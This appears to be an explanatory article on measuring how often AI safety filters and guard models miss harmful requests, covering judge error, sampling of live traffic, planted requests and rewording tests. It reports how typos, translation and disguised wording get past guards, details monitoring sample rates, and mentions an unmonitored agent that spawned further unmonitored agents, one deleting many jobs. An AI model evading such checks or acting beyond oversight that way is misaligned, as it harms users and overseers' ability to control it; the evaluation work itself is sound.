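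A judge's error rates can shift even within one experiment. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a human annotator checked a judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of answers, one written with the agent's memory and one without. The judge's specificity was 95.5% on the answers without memory but 83.5% on those with it. The judge labeled 34% of the answers with memory unsafe, while the annotator labeled 21% unsafe. Correcting the 34% with the error rates from the memory-free answers would lower it only to 32%.

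Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by measuring the judge's error on a random sample from the same population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small set of items that people have labelled as well:

estimated rate = machine rate on the large set − (machine rate − human rate) on the small set

The method works for any judge, even a bad one, and gives narrow intervals if the judge and the people rarely disagree. When misses are rare, they disagree too often for the interval to be narrow. Suppose the large set has 100,000 trials with an observed miss rate of 1.09%, and people label 1,000 trials, confirming one of the 11 misses the judge reported there. The estimate is 1.09% − (1.1% − 0.1%) = 0.09%, which is about right, but the 95% interval reaches up to 0.71%. The human labels alone, with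 one miss in 1,000, give a tighter upper limit of 0.56%.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of the machine labels, because inaccurate ones can make the interval worse. At the best weight for this example, about 0.08, the 100,000 machine labels are worth about as much as 80 more human labels.

These intervals also rely on large-sample approximations, which need more than a handful of real misses in the human sample. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. A random 2.5% sample of these contains between five and six frauds on average. With that many transactions labelled, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time for both prediction-powered inference and plain random sampling. For three methods that let a model choose which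 transactions to label, coverage was only 63% to 82%. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that a sample without such cases leads to underestimates of both the rate and its uncertainty. A judge that resembles the filter risks the same problem, since it will tend to be confident about the items that fooled the filter.

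*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses an imperfect judge to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold, which is closer to what a filter's developer needs to know. But its experiments used thresholds of 1% and above, so they don't show how the method performs at 0.1%. For misses that rare, it is probably sounder to have people check every miss the judge reports and to measure the judge's sensitivity separately, on known misses mixed in with the trials.

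### Eight judges on the same answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in red teaming. They first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

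They then collected answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to 520 harmful requests under each of two attack methods, and ran eight judges from the reviewed papers on all 2,080 answers. The first author also labelled all 1,040 answers for one of the attacks, using a written criterion and without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 as successful attacks. The table compares five of the judges with these labels.

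| Judge | Successes overlooked (of 48) | False successes (of 992) | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |

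The human labels show little difference between the two models. Llama 3 appears more robust than the other model under the HarmBench classifier but less robust under OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator did not count as successes, and 32 of those were refusals. It evaluates only the answer, and it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

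A judge can report the correct total while mislabeling individual cases. One GPT-4o judge without stated criteria reported 48 successes, the same number as the annotator, but 16 of them were false and it overlooked 16 real ones. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. It was 4.6% when that judge's scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

The judge that agreed most closely with the annotator had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99.2%, close to those of the hypothetical judge at the start of this section. If it had the same error rates when judging a filter with a true miss rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten of the misses it reported would be false.

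These findings all depend on the labels of one annotator, which Wan and colleagues call a reference point rather than ground truth. The judges' disagreements don't depend on those labels. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes, so a team with little time for human review could start with the answers on which the judges disagree.

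### Judges on harder material

Safety judges do worse on answers to disguised requests. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 answers that four models gave to reworded harmful queries in Chinese. YuFeng-XGuard, the best at finding unsafe answers, caught 64% of them and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. WildGuard caught 23% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe ones. If people checked every answer the judge flagged in 3,000 trials and confirmed none as a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.16% with YuFeng-XGuard as the judge and 0.43% with WildGuard.

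PolyGuard flagged 69% of the safe answers and 43% of the unsafe ones, so its verdicts were worse than random. But PolyGuard-8B was among the better balanced guards in *TRACE*, with both error rates below 10% on prompts. A judge's accuracy on one task can evidently be a very poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the 21 kinds of rewording. On one kind, no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers, although the models gave an unsafe answer about 70% of the time. An average sensitivity would badly overstate the share of unsafe answers these judges catch on that kind of rewording.

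Yang and colleagues had three AI models label each answer. Experts then inspected a random 20% of the cases where all three agreed and larger shares of the rest. If all three models made the same error, it therefore had an 80% chance of escaping inspection. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found shared errors when it compared four older safety judges with human labels. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

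That paper's title refers to the judges' accuracy, which was often close to 50% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This figure overstates how often the judges would err in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most easy cases such as plain refusals. The share of flagged answers that people judged harmful is more informative: 1,437 of 6,642, or 22%. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false reports of success.

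### When people disagree

Human labels are the standard in all these comparisons, but people disagree too. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators of the ordering chatbot agreed on 72 of 80 conversations, or 90%. Most conversations had no defect, so chance would have produced 74% agreement, and kappa was 0.61. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts who labelled 270 model responses had a kappa of 0.69. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) chose borderline prompts that a strong guard model had classified wrongly, and kappa was lower, at 0.55. Annotators agreed most on the clear-cut cases, and their disagreements were usually by one step on the scale.

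Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake. The chatbot's annotators differed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. A second reader fixes this kind of error, and the finding suggests that a single careful reader will undercount misses.

In other cases the policy is unclear. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examined 33 responses on which a human rater and an automated judge disagreed. The human labelled 22 of them as safe help, but the judge labelled 15 of those as compliance with the request. The distinction depends on whether the response limits the assistance and offers an alternative, which is hard to decide when it does a little of both. A clearer rule might settle such cases, but more labellers would not.

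Researchers also deliberately define harmful answers differently, so the same answer could be a miss in one study but not in another, even if no labeller made a mistake. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Wan and colleagues did the same for requests about weapons or hacking, but they counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm. An obvious joke could therefore count as harmful in the first study but not in theirs.

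Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, propose a different remedy for each cause of disagreement between labellers. Labellers who misunderstood the task need better training, and ambiguous policy wording needs a rewrite. Where people hold different values, someone has to decide whose view the policy should follow. Majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three causes alike and can override a reasonable minority view. The researchers concede that ambiguity and conflicting values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

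When a filter has very few misses, a few borderline items can decide the result. Suppose 3,000 trials produce no clear misses but five answers on which competent labellers disagree. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1% if none of the five counts as a miss and 0.35% if all of them do. A developer who chooses between these bounds after seeing the result can nearly always choose the lower one, so the adequacy criterion has to include a rule for disputed items. Without such a rule, the developer should report both bounds.

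## Spot checks of live traffic

Correct labels are of limited use if the test items differ from what people send. Developers can address this by testing on live traffic, with a judge labeling a random sample of the messages the filter let through. This works well for common harms, but the harms that worry developers most are so rare that a check of a few thousand messages would usually find none even if the filter were switched off.

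### The population behind a test result

Reliability engineers start from an operational profile, which lists everything users do with a system and how often they do it. Musa (1999), whose team introduced the idea in the 1980s, gives the example of a telephone service where answered voice calls of one type make up 18% of operations, unanswered calls of that type 17%, and fax calls 15%. Testers then draw test cases in those proportions. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) likewise defines the population for software testing as all possible scenarios of use, each at its true frequency.

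A filter's miss rate depends on the mix of requests it receives, because it is an average over different kinds of request. Suppose a filter misses 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 20% of disguised ones. If 90% of the harmful requests in a test set are plainly worded and the rest are disguised, the filter misses 2.9% of them. If half of the harmful requests in live traffic are disguised, it misses 10.5%. A tester who knows the live proportions can reweight the test results to match, but attackers can change those proportions. Once they learn that disguised requests get through, they send more of them, and the miss rate rises even though the filter hasn't changed.

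In the extreme case, which Kaur describes, a filter fails on one kind of request that almost never occurs in the test set but makes up nearly all of the live traffic. A test of any size could find no misses while the filter fails on nearly all live requests. So a clean result on one population puts no bound on the miss rate in another, unless the tester has an argument linking the two. For example, the tester might argue that the test items are a random sample of last month's harmful requests and that this month's are similar.

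Kaur also measured how closely the AdvBench and HarmBench suites resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on a measure based on shared words and 0.19 on one based on a neural network's sentence representations. Their similarity to the user queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. On two other distance measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so good results on both are not two independent pieces of evidence about live traffic.

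This comparison is limited, as Kaur states, because it uses ordinary user queries. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from those queries and still closely resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that public chat datasets skew toward casual conversation, so they are an imperfect sample even of ordinary use. A company that runs a filter can avoid most of these problems by sampling its own traffic.

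### A random check of 10,000 messages

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages in a week, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are harmful. Reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen messages that the filter let through. If the filter is switched off, all 100 harmful messages got through, and the chance that the reviewers see none of them is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

If the filter is on and catches 90 of the 100, the chance of a clean check is 99%. A clean check is therefore almost as likely with no filter as with a fairly good one. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the filter was off should still put that chance at 48% after a clean check.

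The upper bound for a clean result is also too high to help. For 10,000 messages it is 0.03%, which allows for up to 3,000 harmful messages among the 10 million, thirty times as many as the service received.

A bigger sample would work, but it has to be very large. Suppose reviewers have confirmed that 90 of the blocked messages were harmful. A miss rate of 50% would mean that another 90 harmful messages got through. To rule that out, reviewers need to check about 330,000 of the messages that got through and find no harmful ones. To rule out a miss rate of 10%, they need to check about 2.6 million, which would take one person more than ten years of full-time work at 30 seconds per message. A model can label the messages far faster, but if it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, people still have to read 26,000 flagged messages.

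Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. In large lawsuits, they use software to separate documents that may be relevant from those they can discard, then check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. The test is practical because relevant documents are much more common than bioweapons requests, so a sample of a few thousand will contain some if the software missed many.

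Even so, the elusion rate is easy to misread. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, and the software selects 10,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. The other 8,000 relevant documents are among the 990,000 discarded, for an elusion rate of 0.8%. That sounds excellent, but the search missed 80% of what it was looking for. The figure that matters is recall:

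recall = relevant items found / (relevant items found + elusion rate × items discarded)

Similarly, even with its filter switched off, the company in the first example could truthfully say that 99.999% of the messages that got through were harmless.

### Sampling by the filter's score

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they look where misses are likely. A message that scores just below the blocking threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one that scores near zero. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the messages into bands by score, checks a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and corrects for the unequal shares afterward. With N_h messages in band h, of which reviewers check n_h and find k_h misses, the estimate is

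estimated misses = Σ (over all bands h) N_h × k_h / n_h

Each checked message represents N_h / n_h messages in its band, so each miss that reviewers find counts as that many misses. The elusion rate is the estimated number of misses divided by the total number of messages that got through.

In the following invented example, a weaker filter has missed 40 of the week's 100 harmful messages. Reviewers again check 10,000 messages.

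| Score band | Messages let through | Misses among them | Messages checked | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 30 | 6,000 | 9 |
| Middle | 980,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Lowest | 9,000,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain no misses 96% of the time, while the stratified sample almost always contains several. If reviewers find nine misses in the top band and none elsewhere, the estimate is 20,000 × 9 / 6,000 = 30 misses. This result rules out the idea that the filter misses almost nothing and gives the developers nine real examples to study.

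Because of the lowest band, the estimate is usually too low and very occasionally much too high, so it is correct only on average. The band adds nothing in most checks, but about once in 1,100 such checks, reviewers would find one of its four misses, and that single message would add 4,500 to the estimate.

The usual margin-of-error formula makes this worse because it uses the share of misses that reviewers observed in each band, so a band with no observed misses appears to have no uncertainty. In the example, the formula gives 30 misses, plus or minus about 16. But 2,000 clean messages in the lowest band are compatible with a miss rate of 0.15% there, or about 13,500 misses.

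Reallocating the checks among the bands does not solve this. Under the standard rule for maximizing the estimate's precision, each band's share of the checks is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. Here, about 65% of the checks would go to the lowest band, where reviewers would almost certainly find nothing. Concentrating on the higher bands would find more misses but give a poor estimate of how many there are in total.

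Harmful messages with very low scores are also the most worrying, because an attacker who has found a reliable way to make dangerous requests look innocent to the filter will produce them. A tester who samples by the filter's own score will seldom look at these messages. Testers can instead form the bands using another signal, such as a different model's score, outside complaints, or the account's history. This helps to the extent that the other signal makes different mistakes from the filter.

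rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, lists the rates at which Anthropic samples its staff's use of its models. (This monitoring looks for misbehavior by the models, not for misuse by customers.) One monitor reads all the output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. Another reads 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a single bad action has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample.

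The alternative to sampling is to have a model read everything. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic went through about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. These were not filter misses, but the same sampling arithmetic applies. If each of the four tests had left evidence in only one transcript, a random check of 10,000 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of that evidence, and a 50% chance would have required a sample of 76 million. A full scan avoids the sampling problem, but it still finds only what the model reading the transcripts can recognize.

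Sampling single messages can also miss harmful use, because a person who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions may never send a message that a judge would call harmful. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, and rud.is reports that the company caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests. To count these misses, a tester would have to sample accounts and read weeks of messages from each. That sample couldn't include customers whose agreements forbid Anthropic to keep their data.

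### Planting known harmful requests

Testers can avoid the problem of rarity by sending harmful requests themselves. In the earlier example, with the filter off, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful message. A single planted request would probably have shown within seconds that the filter was off.

Testers can plant known harmful requests by sending them through ordinary accounts, then record what happens to each. If the filter blocks all 299 varied requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind is below 1%, no matter how rare they are in real traffic. As with any labeled test set, the result applies only to the kinds of request the testers thought of.

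Planted requests test the whole path that a real request takes. A laboratory test runs only the classifier, while a planted request also shows whether the live service sends its traffic to the classifier, whether the block takes effect, and whether the flag reaches a human reviewer. Each step can fail separately. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes test results for Anthropic's two-stage monitoring of internal use. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the genuine problems that the first stage had found. A company that followed its planted items only as far as the first stage would have overestimated its chance of noticing a problem.

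The model may answer a planted request that the filter misses, so testers have to keep the answers secure. Reviewers shouldn't know which items are planted, or they may read them more attentively than usual. The company also has to remove planted items from its statistics later, which tempts engineers to flag them. If the live system has access to the flag, it may treat planted requests differently from real ones, and the test results then no longer show what happens to real users.

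### What companies publish

Social media platforms have long published estimates from live samples. Meta and YouTube have people label random samples of what users viewed, and report prevalence, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Unlike a count of removed posts, prevalence can include violations that the platform's detectors missed. It works well for violations that account for one view in a thousand, since a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten. For some of its rarest categories, Meta has given only an upper limit because its samples contained too few violations for an estimate.

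AI companies also publish other evidence from live monitoring, such as counts of detected abuse. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against a database of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Such a count is the number of real cases multiplied by the share that the company detects, and outsiders know neither. The count could double next year because of more abuse, more users or a better classifier, and it would fall if somebody broke the classifier.

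Threat reports describe individual cases in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Some were large, including one in which a criminal group used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack more organizations. The report describes its cases as the most notable and novel that the team found and says they "aren't typical misuse", so readers cannot treat them as a representative sample of misuse.

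Each case in a threat report where a model gave real help to an attacker is one the safeguards did not stop in time. Together, these cases give a lower bound on the number of misses. Showing that a filter works requires an upper bound, which detected cases cannot provide, however many there are.

The same report states that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. This could mean that the safeguards worked, or that attackers got past them in ways the monitoring also missed, which is a real possibility when the safeguards and the monitoring use similar classifiers. The finding is evidence that the safeguards work only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected such activity, and planted items are one way to measure that.

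In principle, comparing the cases found by two separate detectors gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one detector finds 100 cases of misuse and another finds 80, with 40 cases on both lists. The second detector found 40% of the first one's cases. If it also finds 40% of all cases, the total is 80 / 0.4 = 200. The two lists together contain 140 different cases, so 60 remain undetected. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. But the calculation requires the two detectors to work independently. Cleverly disguised misuse is likely to escape both, which would make the true total higher than 200, possibly much higher.

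### Eleven months of traffic without a filter

All of these methods assume the filter is running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that for almost a year one large stream of the company's traffic had no working filter against biological weapons requests.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes traffic from people whom outside vendors hire to talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and the company thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

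The cause was a flag intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of messages that the classifiers would have flagged, so none of those messages reached a reviewer. No test of the classifiers could have revealed this, because nothing was wrong with them.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. According to rud.is, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

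These numbers happen to be close to those in the invented example. If each flagged transcript counts as one exchange, 1,197 in 133 million is 0.9 per 100,000, and a random check of 10,000 exchanges would have contained none of them about 91% of the time, even though the traffic had no filter. Longer transcripts would make finding one somewhat more likely.

How reassuring the review is depends partly on how people might misuse a model. Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated conversations over weeks. If someone sent 20 dangerous messages over that time, a judge that catches only 20% of such messages would flag at least one of them 99% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. thezvi doubts the premise, because a person stuck on one step might need only one good answer, and the same judge would miss that single exchange 80% of the time.

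The gap also changes what a miss rate means. If u is the share of harmful requests that never reach the filter, and m is the filter's miss rate on those that do, then

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

With m at 0.1% and u at 1%, the overall miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate a developer would estimate from tests of the filter. Even a perfect filter would only lower it to 1%, so the developer would do better to look for unfiltered traffic than to run more tests on the classifier.

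In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. After the discovery, it retroactively raised that rating to low in August. thezvi thinks the most important worry, which Anthropic shares, is that other gaps like this exist. The report describes at least one other case of missing oversight, though it involved monitoring rather than a misuse filter. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored set an agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. rud.is notes that people found out because of the deletion.

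Traffic that bypasses the filter is much easier to detect than rare misses. A company can compare the number of messages its models answered with the number its filter scored for each route by which requests arrive. If the numbers differ, some messages are bypassing the filter.

Counting false alarms also helps show whether a filter is running. In the month-long trial described earlier, Anthropic's later filter system refused 0.05% of ordinary exchanges. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 refusals, and even a hundredth of that rate would have produced several hundred. A route with that much traffic and no refusals almost certainly has no working filter. Planting a few harmful requests on every route would confirm this, if they carry the same flags as the real traffic on that route.

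## Tests that reword a request and compare the verdicts

Requests that people have confirmed as harmful are scarce, so testers reuse each one by rewording it and running it again. If a filter blocks a request but lets through the same request with a typo, the tester knows that one of the verdicts is wrong without needing anyone to judge whether the request was harmful. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

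### From shortest routes to safety filters

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A program that returns 34 one way and 31 the other has a fault, whatever the true distance is. If it returns the same wrong distance both ways, the test misses the fault.

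The rule that connects the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

input relation (x₁, x₂) ⇒ output relation (f(x₁), f(x₂))

For a filter, f is the classifier, x₁ is the original request and x₂ is the altered one. If x₂ paraphrases x₁, for example, f(x₁) should equal f(x₂). *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the system, so a correct filter would never violate it.

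A test has five steps:

1. Choose a seed, which is an ordinary input such as a request from a test set or from live traffic.
2. Transform it in a known way to get a follow-up input.
3. State in advance how the two verdicts should be related.
4. Run the filter on both inputs and compare the verdicts.
5. Check that the transformation did what it was supposed to do, usually that the meaning survived.

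A tester might give a forum's insult filter the seed "You are a complete idiot" and two follow-ups, one with a typo ("You are a compelte idiot") and one translated into German ("Du bist ein kompletter Idiot"). All three should get the same verdict, whether or not the forum's rules forbid this insult. If the filter removes the seed and the translation but leaves the version with the typo, it has made at least one mistake. Without knowing the rules, the tester can't say whether the filter missed one insult or raised two false alarms.

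Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that one relation, once defined, can check millions of automatically generated pairs without labels. Terragni suggests running such tests whenever a model or its instructions change and tracking whether the failure rate changes over time.

Researchers have started to write relations specifically for safety. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a multilingual benchmark by Xing and colleagues that uses seven relations to check whether a model's safety behavior stays consistent under controlled changes. It also describes JailGuard, a defense that makes several variants of an incoming request and treats differing responses as a sign of an attack. The paper's own method uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts to test and whether the model should refuse them.

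### Edits that should change the verdict

Some small edits make a harmful text harmless, so the filter's verdict should change too. A forum filter that removes "You are an idiot" should allow "You are not an idiot".

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test set for hate speech filters around such contrasts. They chose 29 functional tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover different ways of expressing hate. The other 11 contain harmless texts written as minimal edits of hateful ones, such as "I hate immigrants" changed to "I love immigrants". Five annotators labelled each case. The researchers dropped cases on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

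Google's Perspective, a commercial filter, classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die", it was right in 5 of 133 cases. It evidently reacted to certain words and phrases more than to the meaning of the sentence. A test that only added typos to hateful texts would not have revealed this weakness, because the right verdict would have been "hateful" every time.

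These results describe filters from around the start of 2021, but the test design has remained in use. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, with 27 functional tests in nine of them and 25 in Mandarin.

### Commercial filters and guard models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to text-moderation products from Google, Baidu and Huawei and to two research models. To find out how people alter toxic messages, they had annotators read 2,000 texts from public datasets. The annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and thought the writers of 121 had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers used these to derive eleven relations, each of which changes a toxic text but keeps it toxic, so the verdict should stay the same.

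They then applied the relations to texts that each filter had caught, and counted how many altered versions it let through. Depending on the relation, Google's filter let through 0% to 84% of the altered abusive texts, and Huawei's let through 0% to 83% of the altered spam.

When the researchers retrained a research model with 300 failed cases added to its training data, the share of altered texts it let through fell from between 12% and 81% to below 6%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts barely fell. But the test after retraining used the same kinds of alteration as the added cases, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind.

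Guard models for chatbots have similar weaknesses. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, both as written and in many altered forms. Llama Guard 3, the most downloaded of the 15, missed 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts as written. When the researchers picked the most damaging of five kinds of typo for each prompt, it missed 20. Some more elaborate alterations defeated nearly every model. The researchers caution against concluding much from the good results, because a test on 100 very obvious prompts can reveal weaknesses but can't establish general robustness.

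More recent work covers guards for AI agents, which allow or block each action before the agent takes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 labelled actions and translated only the user's request into five languages. The action and its label stayed the same, so the verdict should not have changed. Across 19 guards, translation changed up to 12% of a guard's verdicts. The best guards' verdicts hardly changed, while the share of attacks caught by the worst-affected guard fell by 7.4 percentage points in one language. Rewording the requests in English had a smaller effect.

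The changes were concentrated in a few requests. Translating one request raised the share of its 26 actions that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Like a set of near-duplicate prompts, those actions are closer to one trial than to 26. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because all 1,220 actions came from only 58 requests.

### Filters that pass by never changing their verdict

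A filter that returns "safe" for every input passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same, even though it misses every harmful request. So these tests can prove that a filter is inconsistent, but they can't prove that either verdict in a pair is right.

Real filters come close to this extreme. SiftNinja, the other commercial product in HateCheck, got 86.6% of the harmless cases right and only 9% of the hateful ones, because it labelled almost everything harmless. Among the agent guards, the small model Gemma 4 E2B caught 13% of attacks but was one of the steadier guards, changing no more than 3% of its verdicts under any rewording or translation.

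Training a filter for consistency can push it toward "safe" verdicts. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases of chatbot answers and counted a verdict as changed if at least one paraphrase got a different label. Depending on the guard, verdicts changed for between 36% and 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase the average score of its group. Verdicts changed much less often, but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about one percentage point because the training had pushed scores toward "safe". They call such a guard robust "in a trivial sense". Training with a more cautious target than the average also reduced the changes, and it improved accuracy for nearly all the guards.

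The opposite bias, toward flagging too much, can also look like robustness. In Bassani and Sanchez's study, IBM's Granite Guardian models missed at most 5 of the 100 unsafe prompts with typos, far fewer than the other guards. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of the safe prompts with typos, compared with 1% to 3% of the same prompts spelled correctly. They flagged more than 90% of the safe prompts when the spelling was altered in another way. They seem to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. Any test of rewording should therefore make the same alterations to harmless prompts, which exposes this bias.

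A filter can pass a rewording test because it ignores the part of the input that the tester changed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as an agent guard, gave identical verdicts in all five languages. It also gave identical verdicts in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request. The guard caught 97.7% of attacks, since the rest of the record contained everything it needed, but its consistency was not evidence that it understood requests in other languages.

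Tests in which the verdict should change would catch the always-safe filter, which fails all of them. They would not catch a filter that gets every verdict backwards, because it still keeps or changes its verdict when it should and so passes both kinds of test. Comparisons alone cannot show which of two verdicts is right, so the tester needs at least some seeds with known labels. The relation between a labelled seed and its follow-up then determines the follow-up's label. For example, a paraphrase of a harmful request is also harmful, while an edit that removes the harm produces a harmless request. HateCheck works this way, which is why it could reveal SiftNinja's failures.

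Comparisons can find errors without labels, but they can also miss most of them. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 561,000 tests. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as answering questions and judging sentiment, and the datasets came with correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the model's first answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the comparisons flagged only about a quarter of the wrong first answers. In about 11% of the tests, the relation failed although the first answer was right. At least some of these failures exposed a wrong answer to the follow-up, which the labels did not cover. Testers can find out what their own relations would catch in a filter by planting faults in it.

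### Why a violation rate is not a miss rate

A company might report that its filter changed its verdict on only 2% of reworded requests. The share of those requests that the filter misses could be much higher or lower, though readers could easily confuse the two figures.

Let m₀ be the miss rate on a set of harmful requests as originally worded. Let v be the share of caught requests that the filter misses after rewording, and w the share of missed requests that it catches after rewording. Then the miss rate on the reworded requests is

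m₁ = m₀ × (1 − w) + (1 − m₀) × v

and the share of verdicts that change is

change rate = m₀ × w + (1 − m₀) × v

A filter misses 10 of 100 harmful requests. When the requests are reworded, it misses 5 that it used to catch and catches 5 that it used to miss. Its miss rate is still 10%, although 10% of its verdicts have changed. A filter that labels every request safe has a change rate of zero, and its miss rate stays at 100%.

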